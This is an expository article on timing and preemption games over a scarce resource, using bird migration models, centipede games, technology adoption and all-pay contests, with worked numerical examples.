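# Preemption and timing games over a scarce resource

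## What a timing game is and how backward induction solves it

In a timing game, each player decides when to act. Migrating songbirds play one every spring. A male that reaches the breeding grounds before the others can take the best territory, but travelling early is dangerous because an insect-eater may arrive before the weather suits it. A male with no rivals could travel when the journey is safest, but competition for territory gives each male a reason to come earlier. Firms face much the same choice when they decide how soon to adopt a new technology or enter a growing market. Preemption is the economists' term for acting earlier than one would like so that a rival does not act first.

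Field records show the danger. In *Early returning long‐distance migrant males do pay a survival cost*, Lerche‐Jørgensen, Korner‐Nievergelt and colleagues (2018) estimated survival in eight songbird species from birds that volunteers had ringed in Denmark and people later found dead. Among the species that winter in Africa, the earliest spring travellers survived less well than birds that came slightly after their species' average date. On a small Baltic island with a long trapping record, 81% of male pied flycatchers passed before the safest date, against 56% of females, and for redstarts the shares were 79% and 51%. In most bird species the males compete for territory, so competition would produce such a gap, though an early male may also gain more chances to mate. The samples are small (only 22 of the recovered birds were pied flycatchers), and among species that winter within Europe the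 earliest birds survived best.

### Players, dates and payoffs

Kokko (1999), in *Competition for early arrival in migratory birds*, reduces the problem to two birds and two territories, worth B₁ and a smaller B₂. The first bird to arrive takes the better territory and keeps it. Arriving on date t has a cost C(t), which combines the danger of coming early with the loss from breeding late. This cost is smallest on the cost-minimising date, t_o, which a bird would choose if no other bird wanted the territory. Kokko sets the cost on that date to zero, so C(t) measures only what a bird loses by arriving on a different date.

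In *A Stackelberg Game Model of Flocking*, Wang, Moharrami and Liu (2024) define the cost as (t − t_o)²/β, where β is the bird's strength. The cost of arriving two days early is then four times that of arriving one day early, and any given deviation from t_o has a higher cost for a weak bird than for a strong one.

If the two territories were equally good, each bird would arrive on the date that minimises its own cost. If one territory is better, each bird would gain by arriving just before the other, as long as the extra cost is less than B₁ − B₂.

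The first player to arrive is the leader and the second is the follower. Three payoffs, each a function of the date t of the first arrival, describe what is at stake: L(t) goes to the leader, F(t) to the follower, and M(t) to each player if both arrive at the same moment. F(t) already includes whatever the follower sensibly does next. A bird that has lost the better territory has no further reason to hurry, so it comes at t_o and settles for B₂. For two identical birds and a first arrival before t_o, this gives

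L(t) = B₁ − C(t) and F(t) = B₂.

M(t) depends on the rule for ties. If a coin toss decides who gets which territory, M(t) is (B₁ + B₂)/2 − C(t) on average. Wang and colleagues instead give the better territory to the stronger bird, so the two birds have different values of M.

The same description extends to any number of players. *Continuous-time Games of Timing* (Laraki, Solan and Vieille, 2003) defines a timing game by listing what each player receives for every date and every group of players that could act first. With two players, that group is either player alone or both.

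### A pot that grows for four days

A smaller game shows the method of solution. A pot of money is worth 1 on the first day, 2 on the second, 3 on the third and 4 on the fourth. Player A may take it on days 1 and 3, player B on days 2 and 4. Whoever takes the pot keeps all of it, the other player gets nothing, and the game ends. If B leaves it on day 4, it disappears. The players alternate, so they can never act at the same time and M does not apply.

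Backward induction solves a game from its last decision to its first, using each solved step to decide the one before.

| Day | Who decides | Payoff from taking | Payoff from leaving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | B | 4 | 0, because the pot disappears | Take |
| 3 | A | 3 | 0, because B takes on day 4 | Take |
| 2 | B | 2 | 0, because A takes on day 3 | Take |
| 1 | A | 1 | 0, because B takes on day 2 | Take |

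Player A therefore takes 1 at once. The pot would have grown to 4 three days later, so the players together lose 3. Both would prefer a binding agreement to wait until day 4 and split the pot, which would give each of them 2. But the rules don't allow binding agreements, and without one A would take the 3 on day 3. Adding more days doesn't change the outcome, since the same reasoning works backward from any last day.

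### Empty threats and subgame perfection

The table also specifies what each player would do on days the game never reaches, and the day 1 prediction depends on those entries. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, defines a strategy as naming an action for every point at which the player might have to move, including points that the player's own earlier choices keep the game from reaching. So A's strategy must cover day 3 even if A takes the pot on day 1.

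A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A subgame is what remains of the game from some point onward. The pot game has four subgames, one starting on each day, including the whole game. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. The strategies in the table, under which both players take the pot whenever they can, are a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

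Other Nash equilibria are not subgame perfect. Suppose A plans to take the pot on day 1 but to leave it on day 3 if it is still there, and B plans to take it on day 2 and on day 4. Neither player can gain by changing plans alone, since A gets 1 and would get 0 by waiting, while B gets nothing under any plan. If A did wait, however, B would do better to wait too, because A plans to leave the pot on day 3 and B could then collect 4 instead of 2. B's threat to take the pot on day 2 keeps A from waiting, but B would rather not carry it out, so subgame perfection excludes this pair of plans. The pair also fails on day 3, where A would leave the pot and get nothing instead of 3. B makes the same threat in the table's solution, but it is credible there because A would take the 3 if B waited.

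Discarding the empty threat does not change the outcome of this game, because A takes the pot on day 1 in every Nash equilibrium. It does change the outcome in other games, such as Osborne's example of a challenger that can enter a market or stay out and an incumbent that can fight an entrant or give way. If the challenger stays out, it gets 1 and the incumbent gets 2. If the challenger enters and the incumbent gives way, the challenger gets 2 and the incumbent gets 1. If they fight, both get 0. In one Nash equilibrium, the challenger stays out because the incumbent plans to fight. But once the challenger has entered, the incumbent does better by giving way, so in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium the challenger enters and the incumbent gives way. Similarly, a player's vow to arrive first no matter what deters a sensible rival only if keeping the vow would be worthwhile when the time came.

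### How far the reasoning can be trusted

Nannicini (2017), in *Government 2005*, a set of Harvard lecture slides, solves almost the same pot game and points to a difficulty. (In his version, A receives 4 if nobody ever takes the pot, but this doesn't change B's choice on day 4.) If the pot is still on the table on day 2, A has already departed from the solution by passing on day 1. B should take the 2 only if B expects A to take the pot on day 3, and A's first pass gives B reason to doubt that. If B thinks the chance that A will pass again is above one half, B's expected payoff is higher from waiting for the 4.

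Nannicini calls this a centipede game, a name that usually refers to a longer game in Rosenthal's *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (1981). In that game too, the players alternate, the payoffs grow, and the first player stops at once in every Nash equilibrium. But a player who waits loses only one unit if the other player stops next, whereas in the pot game that player loses everything. Near the end of Rosenthal's game, for example, player 2 can stop and receive 9, or wait and receive 8 if player 1 stops next and 11 if player 1 also waits.

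Rosenthal thought players should allow for mistakes. For illustration, he supposed that a player makes the better choice with probability 0.5 + 0.4D, up to a maximum of 1, where D is the difference in payoff between the two choices. At the last move of his game, D is 1, so player 2 makes the worse choice 10% of the time. That chance makes continuing more attractive at the move before, where player 1 now makes the worse choice 22% of the time. The effect grows with each step back from the last move, and the players become certain to continue some way before the calculation reaches the start of the game.

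The same rule, on the same scale, barely changes the outcome of the pot game. A player who chooses wrongly loses 4 on day 4, 3 on day 3 and 2 on day 2, so nobody errs on those days, and A takes the pot on day 1 with probability 0.9. Backward induction is more reliable when a player loses a lot by being overtaken. This matters when interpreting laboratory centipede games, in which players often pass.

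Osborne also offers an interpretation of subgame-perfect equilibrium that does not require players to reason about each other. The equilibrium can describe the settled habits of a population whose members have met many times and occasionally made mistakes, so that each has learned what the others do after every possible move. Applying the concept to birds requires something like this interpretation. Kokko looks for arrival dates that are evolutionarily stable, and her argument does not require birds to work backwards from the end of a game.

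### The war of attrition

In a war of attrition, each player wants the other to act first, but both are worse off the longer they wait. John Maynard Smith introduced the game in 1974 to study conflicts between animals. Two animals contest a fallen prey, the first to give up loses it, and both are worse off the longer the contest lasts. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* defines the game more generally. The return from conceding, L(t), falls with time, but at any date a player earns a higher return, F(t), if the other concedes first.

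Preemption games reverse both conditions. L(t) rises with time, because the pot grows while it lies on the table and a bird's journey becomes safer as t_o approaches. L(t) is also higher than F(t) at the dates when the race takes place. The players would benefit from delay if they could agree on it, but rivalry cuts it short, whereas in a war of attrition rivalry prolongs a delay that only wastes resources.

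Not every timing game is one or the other. *Caller Number Five and related timing games* (Park and Smith, 2008) is named after a radio contest that gives a prize to the fifth caller, so listeners want to be neither first nor last.

The theory has separate roots in economics and biology. Park and Smith date the study of duels, in which two opponents approach each other and choose when to fire, to a 1949 conference at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In economics, the main line of work grew out of research on the adoption of new technology, with papers by Jennifer Reinganum in 1981 and by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole in 1985. The 1985 paper also introduced the growing pot, in a version where either player may grab it in any period. In biology, Maynard Smith's contest dates from 1974, but the idea that birds in better condition arrive first was only argued informally until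 Kokko modelled it.

### What the players can see

Two games with the same prizes and costs can have different solutions if the games differ in what players can observe and when players must commit.

In Wang and colleagues' model, the stronger bird first announces an arrival date and keeps to it, and the weaker bird then chooses its own. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. To solve it by backward induction, we work out the weaker bird's best reply to every possible announcement, then find the announcement that leaves the stronger bird best off given that reply. The stronger bird chooses first but may not arrive first, because the weaker bird can reply with an earlier date.

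Firms that watch one another usually have no such order. Either can move at any moment, and each sees at once whether the other has moved. Laraki and colleagues explain that a single planned date is then not a full strategy, because it doesn't specify what the player would do if the game were still going after that date. A strategy has to cover every date, and a new subgame begins at each one.

Players may also have to choose their times in advance, without seeing each other's choices. Park and Smith give the example of film studios, which settle their release dates long before the films come out. Players can't change their plans in response to anything they see during the game, so the only subgame is the whole game and subgame perfection adds nothing to Nash equilibrium. The pot game happens to have the same outcome under this rule. If A secretly writes down day 1 or day 3 and B writes down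 day 2 or day 4, A still writes down day 1.

The timing of technology adoption depends heavily on whether firms can react to each other. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) compares Reinganum's model with Fudenberg and Tirole's. In both, two firms can adopt a machine that becomes cheaper over time, and the first adopter takes business from its rival. In Reinganum's model, the firms fix their adoption dates in advance without seeing each other's choice. One adopts early, the other adopts late, and the early adopter earns more. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, the firms can watch each other and react. The firm that would have adopted late now has a reason to adopt just before its rival, which has the same reason to adopt earlier still. The first adoption therefore moves earlier until the leader earns no more than the follower.

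## Two players, two prizes and the date at which the rival gives up

In Kokko's game, the stronger bird chooses its arrival date first and the weaker bird responds. That order is enough to determine exactly how early the stronger bird must arrive.

Bird 1 is the stronger bird and bird 2 is the weaker. Kokko allows their costs to be lowest on different dates, t₁ and t₂. On any date before t₁, the cost is higher for bird 2.

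Suppose bird 1 plans to arrive on its own best date. Bird 2 could take the better territory by arriving just before it, which would gain bird 2 the difference B₁ − B₂ at a cost of C₂(t₁). If the difference is no larger than that cost, bird 2 has no reason to try, and both birds arrive on their own best dates. If the difference is larger, bird 1 has to come earlier, on the date T at which

C₂(T) = B₁ − B₂.

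If bird 2 arrived early enough to beat bird 1 on that date, it would lose exactly as much as it would gain from the better territory. Kokko calls this tipping point the Stackelberg date. Bird 2 gives up first place and arrives at t₂. Bird 1 still gains by arriving at T, because C₁(T) is smaller than C₂(T) and therefore smaller than B₁ − B₂.

In Wang and colleagues' model, the penalty for arriving early is the square of the number of days before a bird's best date, divided by the bird's strength. For example, if two birds have strengths of 8 and 4, and the stronger bird's best date is three days before the weaker bird's, the weaker bird would incur a penalty of 9/4, or 2.25, by arriving on the stronger bird's best date. If the territories are worth 10 and 8, the difference is only 2, so there is no race and the stronger bird gets the better territory without a penalty. If they are worth 10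 and 6, the stronger bird must arrive four days before the weaker bird's best date. This is only one day before its own best date, so its penalty is 1/8.

When both birds have the same best date, t_o, even a small difference between the territories starts a race, because bird 2 loses almost nothing by arriving just before t_o. The examples below all assume a shared best date.

### The race in numbers

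The birds' strengths are still 8 and 4, and the territories are still worth 10 and 6. The table lists the weaker bird's best reply to each date the stronger bird might choose.

| Stronger bird's date | Weaker bird's payoff from arriving just before it | Weaker bird's payoff from giving up | Weaker bird's reply | Stronger bird's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t_o | 10 | 6 | Arrive just before | 6 |
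| 1 day early | 9.75 | 6 | Arrive just before | 5.88 |
| 2 days early | 9 | 6 | Arrive just before | 5.5 |
| 3 days early | 7.75 | 6 | Arrive just before | 4.88 |
| 4 days early | 6 | 6 | Give up | 8 |
| 5 days early | 3.75 | 6 | Give up | 6.88 |

The stronger bird does best by arriving four days early. This reduces its payoff by 16/8 = 2, to 8, while the weaker bird arrives on time and gets 6. Arriving early by less than four days is worse for the stronger bird than arriving on time. If it came three days early, for example, it would incur most of the same loss and still not get the better territory.

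At four days the weaker bird is indifferent, and the solution requires it to give up. If it didn't, the stronger bird would want to come slightly more than four days early, and whatever date it picked, another one closer to four days would be cheaper. (The reply "just before" has a similar flaw, since in continuous time no last instant precedes a given date. The flaw matters more once birds also benefit from arriving together.)

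With this cost function, the tipping point falls √(β₂(B₁ − B₂)) days before t_o, where β₂ is the weaker bird's strength. The stronger bird's strength doesn't appear in the formula because that bird only has to arrive early enough that first place is no longer worth the cost to its rival, and this date depends on the rival's costs. If the stronger bird's strength doubled to 16, it would still arrive four days early, but its cost would fall from 2 to 1. If the weaker bird's strength rose from 4 to 7, the stronger bird would have to arrive 5.3 days early, at a cost of 3.5. So if the best birds in a population start to arrive earlier, they may be doing so because the second-best birds are in better condition.

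A bird's own strength determines whether it gains by arriving first. To deter the stronger bird, the weaker one would have to arrive 5.7 days early. It would lose 8 by doing so, to gain a territory worth only 4 more than the one it can have anyway.

In *Decision-Making on Timing and Route Selection*, Wang and Liu (2025) found the same tipping point in a game where two travellers choose a route as well as a date. A harder route is safer from predators but has a higher cost. When the fixed cost of a route is the same for both travellers, they choose the same route, and their choice doesn't change when the weaker one gives up. The weaker traveller arrives at t_o, as in Kokko's game.

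### How much of the prize the race uses up

At the tipping point the stronger bird pays

C₁(T) = (β₂/β₁)(B₁ − B₂).

The stronger bird therefore loses a share of the prize difference equal to the weaker bird's strength divided by its own. In the example the share is 4/8, so it loses half of the difference of 4. If the rival were only a quarter as strong as the leader, the share would be a quarter. If the two were equally strong, the leader would lose the whole difference and net 6, the same as the follower. Economists call the value lost in competing for a prize rent dissipation. Larger prizes can increase the loss, but they don't change the share. If the better territory were worth 14, the stronger bird would come 5.7 days early and lose 4 of the difference of 8.

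The loss of 2 brings no benefit to the two birds taken together. If both arrived at t_o and the stronger one took the better territory, they would occupy the same territories without that loss. The stronger bird accepts it only to keep the weaker one from trying to take the better territory.

The penalty for arriving early comes from seasonal conditions. *Pay‐offs and penalties of competing migratory schedules* (Drent, Both and colleagues, 2003) describes how northern breeders risk starvation if they arrive too early, while their breeding prospects decline the later they arrive. Without some penalty for early arrival, no date would be too early for a rival to beat.

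Kokko assumes that the cost of arriving on a given date doesn't depend on when other birds arrive. That is doubtful where predators are a main danger. Harts, Kristensen and Kokko, in *Predation can select for later and more synchronous arrival times*, point out that a bird arriving ahead of the rest lacks safety in numbers, and their models show that predation can favour later arrival. In the two-bird game, arriving four days early would then be more dangerous alone than in company, so C(t) could no longer be a fixed curve.

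Whenever strength divides the whole cost, the shape of the cost curve changes the arrival date but not the burned share. Suppose that the cost rises in proportion to the number of days early instead of its square, and that strength still divides it. The weaker bird's cost is then only 1/4 per day, so the stronger bird must arrive 16 days early, but the stronger bird's total cost is still 2.

Other cost functions do change the share. In some numerical examples Kokko uses a cost of e^(kd) − 1, where d is the number of days early and k is smaller for better birds. If the stronger bird's k is half the weaker bird's and the territories still differ by 4, the stronger bird's cost is only 1.24, or 31% of the difference. With a difference of 24 the share falls to a sixth, because the stronger bird's advantage widens as the race moves earlier. Kokko also considers cases where the advantage disappears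 at very early dates. The stronger bird's cost is then nearly the whole difference if the race goes that far, and the arrival of a third competitor can even put the weaker bird ahead.

### Birds that overlook the best territory

The model so far assumes that each bird knows every territory. Kokko relaxes this assumption by replacing the second territory with two lesser ones whose average value is B₂. Each bird inspects two of the three sites at random and settles on the better of those still free.

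The first arrival finds the best territory with probability 2/3. If it does, the second arrival takes one of the lesser sites. If it doesn't, the second arrival has a 2/3 chance of finding the best site unoccupied. The first arrival therefore gets the best territory in 6/9 of cases, the second in 2/9 and neither in 1/9. If the lesser sites are equally good, the advantage of being first shrinks to 4/9 of (B₁ − B₂). Kokko also gives 4/9 for unequal lesser sites, but the probabilities in her table imply that the advantage is then larger by one ninth of the difference between those two sites.

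With a best territory worth 10, two lesser ones worth 6 and strengths of 8 and 4, the advantage drops from 4 to 1.78. The stronger bird now has to arrive only 2.7 days early, which reduces its payoff by 0.89. Its average payoff is 7.78, a little less than before, and the weaker bird's is 6.89 instead of 6. Their combined payoff rises from 14 to 14.67. The birds sometimes leave the best territory empty, but they lose less from this than they gain by arriving less early.

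When sites are plentiful and a bird can inspect only a few, arriving first may give it almost no advantage. Kokko doubts that this is usual. Good habitat tends to fill up, and a late bird may then find no territory.

### Early birds that die

The cost of arriving early has so far been an abstract deduction. If it is a risk of death, a follower has a new reason to wait, because a dead leader leaves its territory vacant. Let s(t) be a bird's chance of surviving arrival on date t. If bird 2 arrives first, its average payoff is s₂(t)B₁. If it waits until t_o behind bird 1, it inherits the better territory whenever bird 1 has died. Bird 1's tipping point, T₁, is the date on which the two options are worth the same to bird 2:

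s₂(T₁)B₁ = s₂(t_o)[(1 − s₁(T₁))B₁ + s₁(T₁)B₂].

Unlike in the basic game, the equation includes the stronger bird's own survival. The rival has more reason to wait if the leader is likely to die.

Bird 2 also has a tipping point, T₂, at which it would deter bird 1. Kokko shows that the later of the two dates applies. By definition, bird 1 is indifferent on T₂ between coming first and following bird 2. Earlier dates are more dangerous, so bird 1 gains by leading on T₁ only if T₁ is later than T₂. The same reasoning applies to bird 2.

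The weaker bird can win this comparison. In this example, the territories are worth 10 and 6, and the stronger bird has a 90% chance of surviving arrival on its best date. Arriving d days early lowers the weaker bird's chance of survival by d² percent of what it would otherwise be, so arriving four days early lowers it by 16%. The table shows three cases.

| Stronger bird's proportional loss | Weaker bird's survival at t_o | Days early needed to deter the weaker bird | Days early needed to deter the stronger bird | Who comes first |
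|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the weaker bird's | 60% | 5.1 | 4.4 | Weaker |
| Half the weaker bird's | 60% | 5.5 | 5.7 | Stronger |
| Half the weaker bird's | 50% | 5.5 | 5.3 | Weaker |

When the proportional losses are equal, the weaker bird arrives 4.4 days early and has only a 48% chance of surviving. The stronger bird can wait until t_o with a 52% chance of finding the better territory empty. It expects a payoff of 7.3 from waiting, compared with 6.6 from arriving early enough to hold the weaker bird off. The weaker bird's expected payoff is still lower, at 4.8.

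The stronger bird comes first only if early arrival reduces its survival by a smaller fraction than it reduces its rival's. Even that isn't enough if the rival has little chance of surviving on any date, as the last row of the table shows, because the rival may then do best to gamble on the better territory.

### Can the stronger bird commit to its date?

In the basic game, once the weaker bird has settled for t_o, the stronger bird would like to move back towards t_o as well and save its 2 units. If the weaker bird foresaw this, it would have no reason to give up. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that both players keep to the dates they choose.

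Birds don't announce their arrival dates, and interpreting the game in evolutionary terms doesn't remove the difficulty. If weak birds always arrived at t_o, a strong bird that came later than the tipping point would still be first and would lose less by coming early. Strong birds would then evolve later arrival dates, until weak birds could benefit from coming early. The tipping point is stable only if weak birds respond to the dates on which strong birds actually arrive.

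The order of choice also matters, and the usual assumption puts the stronger bird at a disadvantage. *The Generalized Stackelberg Equilibrium of the All-Pay Auction with Complete Information* (Konrad and Leininger, 2005) studies contests in which the highest effort wins and each player's effort reduces its own payoff, win or lose. The two birds play such a contest. Each is sure of at least 6, and they compete for the other 4 by coming early. If the stronger bird chooses first, it nets 8. If both choose simultaneously, their dates become random, but the stronger bird still averages 8 and the weaker bird still averages 6.

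If the weaker bird has to commit first, however, the stronger bird wins and keeps the full 10. The weaker bird knows its rival will beat any date at which winning would still be worthwhile, so it arrives at t_o. The stronger bird can then arrive at t_o too and take the better territory under Wang and colleagues' tie rule. Konrad and Leininger also let players decide whether to choose early or late. The strongest player prefers to choose late, unless its closest rival is certain to choose late, in which case it is indifferent. The other players are always indifferent. The stronger bird in Kokko's game would therefore avoid committing first if it could make its rival do so.

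*All‐Pay Contests* (Siegel, 2009) derives the players' payoffs for a much broader class of these contests, with applications such as lobbying and research races. There too, the payoff of a player with an advantage depends on how far its closest excluded rival could go before winning stopped being worthwhile.

### What if the rival's strength is unknown?

The stronger bird must know its rival's costs to find the tipping point. Segev and Sela (2011), in *Sequential All-Pay Auctions with Head Starts*, modeled a contest for a prize of 1 in which each player knows only its own ability, a number between 0 and 1. An effort of x costs a player of ability a the amount x/a. The first player chooses an effort, and the second sees it and either matches it, which is enough to win, or gives up.

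The first player to choose no longer knows its rival's ability, so it makes less effort. In one example, half of all possible rivals have an ability below 1/4. A first player with the highest possible ability makes an effort of 1/4, which costs it 1/4 and deters exactly that half. To deter every possible rival, it would have to spend as much as the prize is worth. If able rivals are common enough relative to weak ones, the first player makes no effort.

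Deng, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Contests with sequential entry and incomplete information*, extended the result to any number of players whose hidden abilities come from the same distribution. Players who choose later always have a higher expected payoff, and if players can decide when to choose, they all wait for the last period. So when abilities are hidden, a player is unlikely to openly commit first unless something outside the players' control imposes that order.

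### What if the owner can lose its territory?

In Kokko's model, the first to arrive keeps its territory for good. In a later paper, *Directions in modelling partial migration*, Kokko (2011) doubts that owners usually have such a complete advantage. Among male tropical kingbirds, for example, dominant males survive better by migrating, and when they return they can take territories from birds that stayed all winter.

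Easy takeovers can reverse the order of arrival. *Priority versus Brute Force* (Härdling, Kokko and Elwood, 2004) models crustaceans in which males seize females and carry them until the females moult and can mate. A long wait exposes the pair to predators, and large males cope with this danger better. When males can't take females from each other, large males start guarding earliest, accepting females that are further from moulting. When takeovers are easy and males often meet guarded females, large males wait until just before mating and then seize a female from a smaller male. When takeovers are moderately common, males of intermediate size guard the longest.

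Broom, Cannings and Vickers (1997), in *A sequential-arrivals model of territory acquisition*, found a similar threshold among birds that arrive one after another and may challenge an owner. Early arrivals take vacant sites and late ones fight, even though the owner is more likely to win.

In the two-bird game, a modest chance of eviction has a milder effect. Suppose the stronger bird can evict the weaker one with probability q, without loss to itself, and the weaker bird can never evict the stronger. First place is then worth only 4(1 − q) extra to the weaker bird, so it gives up sooner, and the stronger bird needs to come only 4√(1 − q) days early. With q = 3/4, the stronger bird comes two days early instead of four and loses 0.5 by doing so instead of 2. It still comes first for any q below 1, because the threat of eviction lets it win without coming as early. Kokko suggested in 1999 that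 the prospect of losing a territory might deter a weak bird from coming early at all. Large males in the crustacean model have a stronger reason to wait, because guarding reduces a male's payoff for as long as it lasts and a male that holds off can look for a female closer to moulting.

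## How the equilibrium changes when arriving together has a benefit

In Kokko's game, a bird gains nothing from its rival's company. But many migrants are safer together, because a predator that meets two birds will usually catch only one. A bird that arrives ahead of the other to get the better territory gives up some of this safety, which may be enough to deter it from arriving early.

*Timing and synchrony of migration in a freshwater fish* documents this kind of danger in roach, which winter in streams and move into a lake for the summer. The lake has many predators, and roach that entered it late survived better. The first arrivals make up a large part of the available prey, while later fish share the danger with those already there.

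In the models of Harts and colleagues, safety in numbers favours later arrival. It can also draw arrival dates together, because a bird that arrives after the others may fail to get a territory. Many different dates can therefore be stable, and a population tends to keep the date it has settled on. When there are only two birds and one chooses first, the outcome is usually unique.

Wang and colleagues add a benefit of travelling together to Kokko's game. The risk of travel reduces a lone bird's payoff by r, but if two birds travel together, it reduces each bird's payoff by r/2. The other rules stay the same. The stronger bird chooses first and wins ties, and arriving d days early reduces a bird's payoff by d²/β. D is the difference in value between the territories, B₁ − B₂.

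In the examples below, r is 2, the birds' strengths are 4.5 and 4, and the territories are worth 6 + D and 6. A bird that arrives on time and takes the lesser territory gets 5 if it has company and 4 if it doesn't.

### Company only at the same moment

The first version of the model, which Wang, DuBay and Liu published in 2023, treats two birds as a flock only if they arrive at exactly the same moment. Suppose the stronger bird announces t_o. If the weaker bird joins it, the weaker bird gets B₂ − r/2. If the weaker bird comes just before it, the weaker bird gets the better territory but travels alone, for a payoff of almost B₁ − r. Joining is better whenever

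D ≤ r/2.

Both birds then arrive at t_o. This is the best possible outcome for the stronger bird, which gets the better territory, the lowest travel cost and the lower risk. The condition does not depend on either bird's strength, because arriving just before t_o adds almost nothing to a bird's travel cost.

If D is larger than r/2, the weaker bird prefers overtaking to joining, whatever date its rival picks. The stronger bird therefore has to make it give up, which it does by arriving √(β₂D) days early, the same tipping point as in the basic game. The risk doesn't affect this date because the weaker bird travels alone whether it overtakes or gives up.

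The outcome changes abruptly at D = r/2. When D is 1, both birds arrive on time and get 6 and 5. When D is 1.1, the stronger bird arrives 2.1 days early, which lowers its payoff by 0.98, and both birds lose the benefit of company. Their payoffs are now 4.12 and 4. Their combined payoff is 2.98 lower than if they had arrived together on time, although the territories differ by only 1.1. In the basic game, the loss from racing could never exceed the difference between the prizes, but here the birds also lose the benefit of arriving together.

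### Company within a day

Few flocks would meet such a strict definition. Wang and colleagues point out that hawks usually hunt migrating birds no more than once an hour, so birds that arrive within a few hours of each other share the danger. In their 2024 model, two birds therefore count as a flock if they arrive no more than one unit of time apart. The unit here is a day, but it could be an hour or a week.

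Competition is fiercer when birds can arrive a few minutes apart and still share the risk. In the 2023 model, the weaker bird lost the benefit of company if it overtook its rival. Now it can keep that benefit and also take the better territory.

To find the equilibrium, suppose the stronger bird announces a date d days before t_o. The weaker bird has at most three replies worth considering:

| Weaker bird's reply | Its payoff |
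|---|---|
| Just before its rival | Almost B₁ − d²/β₂ − r/2 |
| One day after its rival (if d is more than 1) | B₂ − (d − 1)²/β₂ − r/2 |
| On time | B₂ − r/2 if d is at most 1, otherwise B₂ − r |

Any other date is worse. For example, a bird that arrives half a day after its rival has the same company as one that arrives a full day after, but loses more by travelling earlier.

The tipping point depends on what the weaker bird does when it gives up. If the prize difference is small, the stronger bird needs to come less than a day early, so the weaker bird can arrive on time without leaving the flock. Setting the first payoff equal to the third gives d²/β₂ = D, so the tipping point is again √(β₂D), which is at most a day early if β₂D ≤ 1.

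With a larger difference, the weaker bird can stay in the flock only by coming early itself. If it follows by a day, the tipping point satisfies

d² − (d − 1)² = β₂D, so d = (β₂D + 1)/2.

Following is worthwhile as long as its travel penalty, (d − 1)²/β₂, is no more than the r/2 it saves. At this tipping point, that condition becomes β₂D ≤ 1 + √(2rβ₂). When β₂D exceeds this limit, the weaker bird arrives alone and on time. Giving up would then deprive it of company, so the stronger bird needs a longer lead to deter it, and the tipping point is √(β₂(D + r/2)).

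The stronger bird must also want to come that early. If it arrives on time but lets its rival arrive a few minutes earlier, it still has company and gets B₂ − r/2. In the 2023 model, the bird that came second was alone. Losing the race is therefore less bad for the stronger bird than in that model, and in some cases it prefers to lose.

| What the weaker bird does when it gives up | Tipping point (days early) | Range of D | Stronger bird is willing to come if |
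|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives on time, in the flock | √(β₂D) | β₂D ≤ 1 | Always |
| Follows by a day, in the flock | (β₂D + 1)/2 | 1 < β₂D ≤ 1 + √(2rβ₂) | d²/β₁ ≤ D |
| Arrives on time, alone | √(β₂(D + r/2)) | β₂D ≥ 1 + √(2rβ₂) | d²/β₁ ≤ D − r/2 |

With D = 0.4, for example, the stronger bird comes 1.3 days early and the weaker bird 0.3 days early. In the basic game and the 2023 model, the weaker bird always arrived on time. Here it comes early for the benefit of company, although it has given up the better territory.

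If the stronger bird isn't willing to come early enough to deter the weaker one, the game has no pure equilibrium, meaning one in which each bird picks a single date instead of choosing at random. With strengths of 4.5 and 4, this happens for every D between 0.5 and 17. The range is wide because the birds are almost equally strong, so the stronger one would have to come very early to deter the other. If the stronger bird's strength were 8, the range would shrink to between 1.25 and 3, and at a strength of 36 it would disappear.

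Wang and colleagues conclude that the stronger bird arrives first in every equilibrium of this version. That is correct, but only because there is no equilibrium in the cases where the weaker bird would arrive first.

### The same game in whole days

The gap disappears if the birds can arrive only on whole days. The weaker bird must now arrive a full day earlier to overtake its rival, which still leaves it inside the flock. The table gives the weaker bird's payoffs for each date the stronger bird might announce.

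| Stronger bird's date | Weaker bird overtakes by a day | Weaker bird follows by a day | Weaker bird arrives on time | It overtakes if D is more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 4.75 + D | – | 5 | 0.25 |
| 1 day early | 4 + D | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 days early | 2.75 + D | 4.75 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 days early | 1 + D | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 days early | D − 1.25 | 2.75 | 4 | 5.25 |

The stronger bird compares its payoff from arriving just early enough to hold off its rival with its payoff from losing. If it is going to lose, its best choice is to arrive on time, one day after the weaker bird, for a payoff of 5. The outcome is different for each of the five values of D.

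When D = 0.2 and the stronger bird arrives on time, the weaker bird gets 5 by joining it and 4.95 by coming a day earlier. Both arrive on time, and the stronger bird gets 5.2.

When **D = 0.5**, the weaker bird would now overtake a rival that arrived on time, because doing so raises its payoff from 5 to 5.25. If the stronger bird comes one day early, overtaking is worth only 4.5, so the weaker bird arrives on time. The stronger bird then gets 5.28, which is more than 5.

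**When D = 1.9**, a lead of one day is too short, because the weaker bird would get 5.9 by overtaking. If the stronger bird comes two days early, the weaker bird gets 4.65 by overtaking, 4.75 by following a day later and 4 by arriving on time alone. The stronger bird therefore comes two days early and gets 6.01, and the weaker bird comes one day early.

When **D = 4**, the stronger bird would have to come four days early to deter the weaker bird from overtaking it, because the weaker bird gets 5 by overtaking a three-day lead and 4 by giving up. But the stronger bird would lose 3.56 by coming four days early and would be alone, which would leave it with 4.44. It does better to arrive on time, and the weaker bird comes one day early.

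When D = 5, arriving four days early is still enough to deter the weaker bird from overtaking, since it gets 3.75 by overtaking and 4 by arriving on time alone. The better territory is now valuable enough for the stronger bird to come that early, which gives it 5.44.

The same comparisons give the general rule. Both birds arrive on time if D ≤ 1/β₂. Company does not affect this threshold because the weaker bird has company whether it joins or overtakes, so only the penalty for moving a whole day deters it. If D is between 1/β₂ and 4/β₂, the stronger bird arrives one day early and the weaker bird arrives on time.

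For larger differences, the lead needed is k*, the smallest whole number that is at least as large as either β₂D/4 or √(β₂(D + r/2)) − 1. The first expression compares overtaking with following, and the second compares it with arriving on time alone. The weaker bird stays in the flock if its travel cost, (k* − 1)²/β₂, is no more than r/2, which means

k* ≤ 1 + √(rβ₂/2).

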